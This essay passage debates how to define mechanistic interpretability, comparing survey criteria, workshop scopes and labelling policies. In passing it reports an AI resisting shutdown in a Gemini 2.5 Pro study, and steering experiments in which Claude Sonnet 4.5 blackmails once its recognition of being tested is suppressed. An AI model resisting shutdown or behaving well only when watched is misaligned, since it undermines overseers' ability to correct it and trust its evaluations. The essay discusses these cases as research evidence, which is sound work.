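Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic gives tasks a smaller role. According to the Google DeepMind team, Lindsey's group of five starts with an interesting question or strange behaviour and tries whatever seems promising, including features, probes, steering and prefill attacks, until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

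The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows why success on a task may not show understanding. A natural task would have been to find a steering vector that stops the model from remarking that it is being tested. Several vectors did this completely without making the model blackmail anyone, while others led to blackmail. Researchers would have missed this difference if they had stopped at the first vector that passed.

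Choosing the task last also reduces the risk of over-optimisation, since researchers can't tune their methods to a test they haven't chosen yet. But it creates another risk, because researchers who already have a finding can look for a task that supports it. The Google DeepMind team allows researchers to choose the task afterwards, as long as it gives objective evidence for what they claim to have found. Such a task is most convincing if its outcome would have been surprising without the explanation, and if the researchers report the other tasks they tried.

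## Where the field could draw the line

People who write surveys or organise workshops have to define mechanistic interpretability in order to choose which papers to include. The survey by Barez and colleagues has the most explicit rule, which requires a paper to engage with a model's internals and make a causal claim backed by an intervention. Saphra, who had helped to separate the four meanings of "mechanistic", is a co-author. The rule falls between the two technical meanings. It is stricter than the broad sense, because reading activations isn't enough, and looser than the narrow sense, because a measured effect of steering qualifies even if nobody knows the mechanism behind it.

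Barez and colleagues don't apply the rule consistently. They hold probes to it but classify sparse autoencoders as mechanistic without applying it, even though they warn that many of the features may play no causal role. They also list tools that put activations into words among the mainstream mechanistic approaches, including natural language autoencoders, whose developers call the verbaliser non-mechanistic. Their most formal definition requires only that researchers examine a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Some inconsistency is hard to avoid in a survey with 27 authors, but it means that nobody can use the survey to settle a borderline case.

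### Six orientations

The survey's introduction describes pragmatic work as one direction within safety-driven mechanistic interpretability research. A later chapter treats it as one of six research orientations in AI interpretability as a whole. The other five are ambitious interpretability; developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's abilities form during training; "interpretability across time", which tries to predict and control what training produces; introspective interpretability, which trains models to explain themselves; and automated interpretability, which uses AI systems for much of the analysis.

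The wider heading is more accurate. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that pragmatic researchers may use methods that don't involve internals. Two of the four common techniques they list, prompting and monitoring a model's written reasoning, fail the survey's first criterion. Introspective methods can fail it too, since anyone can ask a model to explain itself in a chat window.

Barez and colleagues also distinguish an orientation, a research programme with its own goals and assumptions, from a method, which people in different orientations can use. Their two criteria apply to single analyses, whereas "pragmatic" describes a programme. Pragmatic interpretability can therefore include both mechanistic and non-mechanistic analyses, much as a hospital's work includes surgery and other kinds of care.

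Their comparison of the orientations is less reliable. They rate pragmatic work as quick to have an impact, highly scalable, and moderately robust to a model that tries to deceive researchers. They rate ambitious work as slow to have an impact and hard to scale, but highly robust to deception. These ratings are judgements unsupported by measurements, and the last one describes what ambitious work could do if it succeeded, since Barez and colleagues accept that current tools fall far short. They also describe the main focus of pragmatic work as immediate safety interventions. That description fits the misuse probes for Gemini better than most proxy tasks, and elsewhere in the survey they say the approach serves longer-term goals.

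### What a research agenda and two workshops let in

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) draws the line by the kind of question researchers ask. It distinguishes researchers who build models that are easy to understand from the start, those who ask why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic researchers, who ask how a model solves a general class of problems. For example, a small transformer learned to do modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, by using a Fourier transform. Describing that method explains how the model does such sums in general, rather than why it gave one particular answer.

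Sharkey and colleagues say people understand how a network makes decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. These goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and modifying internal mechanisms to change behaviour. The review has 29 authors, including Nanda, Conmy, Bau and Casper, and came out eleven months before Nanda and Conmy's team made its announcement. It combines the authors' views and doesn't necessarily represent what any one of them thinks, and these four disagree considerably.

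The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS, another major machine-learning conference, welcomed papers that "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them". This is close to the Google DeepMind team's definition, and Nanda was one of the organisers. The NeurIPS programme also names Barez, Geiger and Wiegreffe, so people who define the field differently ran the workshop together. In August, they described the scope more loosely in a *Reminder* (2025) about the deadline, welcoming anything that helps people understand models, "even in unconventional ways". That passage doesn't mention internals, but its examples are mostly unusual kinds of paper, such as replications, critiques and teaching materials, rather than black-box studies.

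The organisers of the next workshop invited work on all aspects of the field, including applications (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme partly to encourage debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches "in the field". They therefore treat pragmatic interpretability as one side of a debate among mechanistic interpretability researchers, although this doesn't commit them to counting every pragmatic project as mechanistic interpretability.

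On a plain reading, these scopes treat three common kinds of pragmatic work as follows:

| Scope | Steering for control | Probes for monitoring | Black-box explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barez and colleagues' criteria | Yes, if researchers measure the effect | Not until an intervention tests the probe | No |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Yes, as an application | Yes, as an application | No |
| NeurIPS 2025 workshop | If it improves understanding | If it improves understanding | Not on the July wording, possibly on the August wording |
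| ICML 2026 workshop | Probably, as an application | Probably, as an application | Unclear |

Work on model internals mostly counts as mechanistic interpretability, sometimes with conditions, while black-box explanation mostly doesn't. The Google DeepMind team's programme includes both, so the team's answer of "no" is easy to defend for the programme as a whole.

Another option is to treat mechanistic interpretability as one topic within a broader field, as the language researchers who run the BlackboxNLP workshop do. Their 2026 call for papers describes it as "reverse engineering approaches" and lists it as one of sixteen topics. Steering, decoding information from a model's representations, and turning insights into practical solutions are separate topics. A narrow definition does little harm there, because researchers can still submit papers that fall outside it.

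There are also venues for black-box explanations. CogInterp, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, covered the cognitive processes that lie between behavioural tests and mechanistic interpretability. The organisers of the *1st Workshop on the Interplay of Model Behavior and Model Internals* at COLM, a conference on language models, complained that separate communities study behaviour and internals, and invited work on either or both.

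### Keeping the label for causal explanations

The field could call work mechanistic only if it at least partly explains how a network's components produce an effect and an intervention has supported that explanation. The study of induction heads would count, but steering alone wouldn't.

Readers could then learn something about a paper's evidence from the label. Reviewers would know to ask which intervention the researchers ran and what result would have counted against their claim. Some earlier work would also count as mechanistic, regardless of which community produced it. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, language researchers had found causal as well as correlational links between attention and syntax by 2019, and many early studies of single neurons used interventions to check their findings.

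However, the policy fits current usage badly. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that research under the label rarely referred to causality. Much work on sparse autoencoders would lose the label until someone tested the features. So would some of the older work that Barez and colleagues include in the field's history, such as Jeffrey Elman's 1991 study of how the hidden activations of a small recurrent network changed as it read a sentence.

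Readers might also mistake a causal explanation for a complete one. Researchers can correctly show that a component retrieves facts about Paris and still miss other components that do the same job. Barez and colleagues add that even a well-tested mechanism doesn't guarantee that anyone can reliably control the behaviour.

A strict label would teach newcomers early to use interventions to check what a probe finds. But it could also teach them to look down on descriptive work, which often identifies what to intervene on. A student who spots a strange pattern in a model's activations has done something useful, and shouldn't feel obliged to add a weak steering experiment just so the paper qualifies.

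### Letting the label cover all work on internals

The field could instead adopt the broad technical sense and count any research that reads or edits weights or activations. This rule is much easier to apply than a causal one, and it fits most of what people now submit as mechanistic interpretability, including sparse autoencoders, probes, steering vectors and activation verbalisers.

It also covers far more of the older research. Elman's study would count, as would work from 2015 in which researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks and brackets. The extra recognition may make little practical difference. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022, and redefining the field wouldn't change those reading lists.

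The main drawback is that readers would learn from the label only which numbers the researchers examined, not what they found. BlackboxNLP's organisers cite recent evidence that popular methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything. If researchers mistook such an explanation for a real one, their paper would still count as mechanistic interpretability under this policy. Reviewers would need another standard to reject it, so the definition wouldn't help them with their most important decision.

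This boundary isn't perfectly clear either. Influence functions estimate how particular training examples affected a model's output, using gradients with respect to its weights. They literally use the model's internals, but Barez and colleagues don't generally count them as mechanistic, because the method traces behaviour to the training data without examining the computation in between.

This policy also wouldn't settle the argument about pragmatic interpretability, because it would still exclude black-box projects like the Gemini shutdown study. Newcomers would find the field easy to enter, but they would see the same name applied to probes, circuits and steering vectors, with no warning that these support different conclusions.

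### Describing the evidence in each paper

Researchers could also stop using the label to convey anything about evidence. Each paper would state what access to the model the researchers had used, what they claimed, and which test the claim had passed. Barez and colleagues do something similar for whole methods. For four pieces of work, the statements might look like this:

| Work | Access used | Claim made | Test passed |
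|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads in small models | Weights and activations | Pairs of attention heads continue repeated patterns and produce much of the model's in-context learning | Ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning |
| Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Activations | Recognising tests accounts for some of the model's good behaviour | Steering raised misbehaviour from 0% to at most 8–9%, and ten random features didn't raise it |
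| Gemini 2.5 Pro and shutdown | Prompts and written reasoning | Conflicting instructions caused much of the resistance | The model always complied after the researchers clarified the prompt |
| Misuse probes for Gemini | Activations | A probe trained on short requests can detect attacks in long ones | The selected probe missed 3% of long attacks |

Two people who disagree about whether steering Claude is mechanistic interpretability could still fill in its row the same way. They could then argue about whether the test supports the claim, which is more useful. The claim in the Gemini row is open to this argument because the clarified prompt also included instructions on how to comply, so a reviewer could reasonably ask the researchers to claim only that the new wording stops the resistance.

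Some reviewers already work like this, using standards that don't require a definition of "mechanistic". The organisers of the NeurIPS 2025 workshop warned that they would reject papers that downplayed or omitted significant limitations, but welcomed papers with inconclusive results if the authors were open about the work's weaknesses. BlackboxNLP's special track on reproducibility encourages researchers to include random baselines, report effect sizes, and test whether results hold for other models and datasets.

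Plain descriptions would also make older research easier to find. A 2018 probing study that checked its results with an intervention would have almost the same description as a similar study from 2024, even if the two research groups had never heard of each other. Readers could then search for a method and a claim instead of a community's name.

The policy relies heavily on authors' honesty and effort. Authors tend to describe their own claims generously, and a required statement can easily turn into boilerplate. Good scientific writing already includes what the researchers did, what they concluded and why. If many papers leave this out now, asking for it probably won't help unless reviewers enforce the request.

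A table of tests can't fully replace the name. Students need a term to search for, and funders need one for the titles of grant programmes. With only the table, newcomers would learn to judge each paper's evidence, but they would get no help deciding what to read first.

The three policies are partly compatible because they suit different uses of the label. A broad label does little harm in a workshop title, which people use only to judge roughly what to expect. Readers rely on a paper's abstract to decide what to believe, so it needs to state the access, the claim and the test. Within the paper, researchers could reserve the phrase "mechanistic explanation" for accounts of how parts interact that have held up under an intervention. This combination keeps most of the clarity of the strict policy without excluding anyone, though it would fail if readers kept treating the workshop title as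 a summary of the evidence.

### Whether an agreed goal would settle the definition

According to an argument from January 2026, the dispute between pragmatic and ambitious researchers persists because the field has no agreed end goal. People label features, search for circuits, train probes and patch activations, but the eventual goal of this work could be explanations that people can understand, scientific knowledge of how networks work, or more capable models.

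According to this argument, researchers should instead aim to make models possible to debug. They would trace a failure to a specific mechanism, change that mechanism with predictable effects, and prove that the change preserves the desired behaviour on a limited, precisely defined set of inputs. They wouldn't try to prove that a model is safe in every situation. Programmers can similarly prove that one routine handles memory correctly without proving that a whole browser never crashes.

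This goal is clear and explains why a readable story about a model isn't enough. It is also very demanding. The Claude steering work falls well short of it, and even the work on induction heads covers at most the first two steps. Debugging in this sense works better as a target for the field than as a condition for belonging to it.

Agreeing on a broader goal probably wouldn't settle the definition, because people can share a goal and disagree about how to reach it. Nanda and Gao, for example, both want interpretability to help make AGI safe. If the goal were simply to fix faulty models, Casper's Bob, who retrains the image classifier on better data, would be doing mechanistic interpretability. The January argument avoids this result only by including mechanisms in the goal. Anyone who accepts that goal has already accepted something close to the narrow technical definition.

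Agreement also seems unlikely. Sharkey and colleagues list five kinds of goal, from monitoring AI systems to learning new things about the world from them, while Bau cares most about human insight. Others would give different goals different names. *Is interpretability for control or for science* reports that the researcher Been Kim reserves "interpretability" for bringing what a machine represents to people, and prefers "controllability" for the opposite aim of bringing a machine's representations closer to human understanding. Much steering would then belong to a neighbouring field, even though the people who do it use the same tools as interpretability researchers and often work in the same teams.

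A stated goal is more useful for judging a single project, because a reviewer can apply it without knowing what the whole field is for. If researchers want to monitor a model for misuse, the reviewer can ask how many attacks their monitor misses and how many false alarms it raises. If they want to explain how the model recognises an attack, the reviewer can ask for an intervention that could have proved the explanation wrong.
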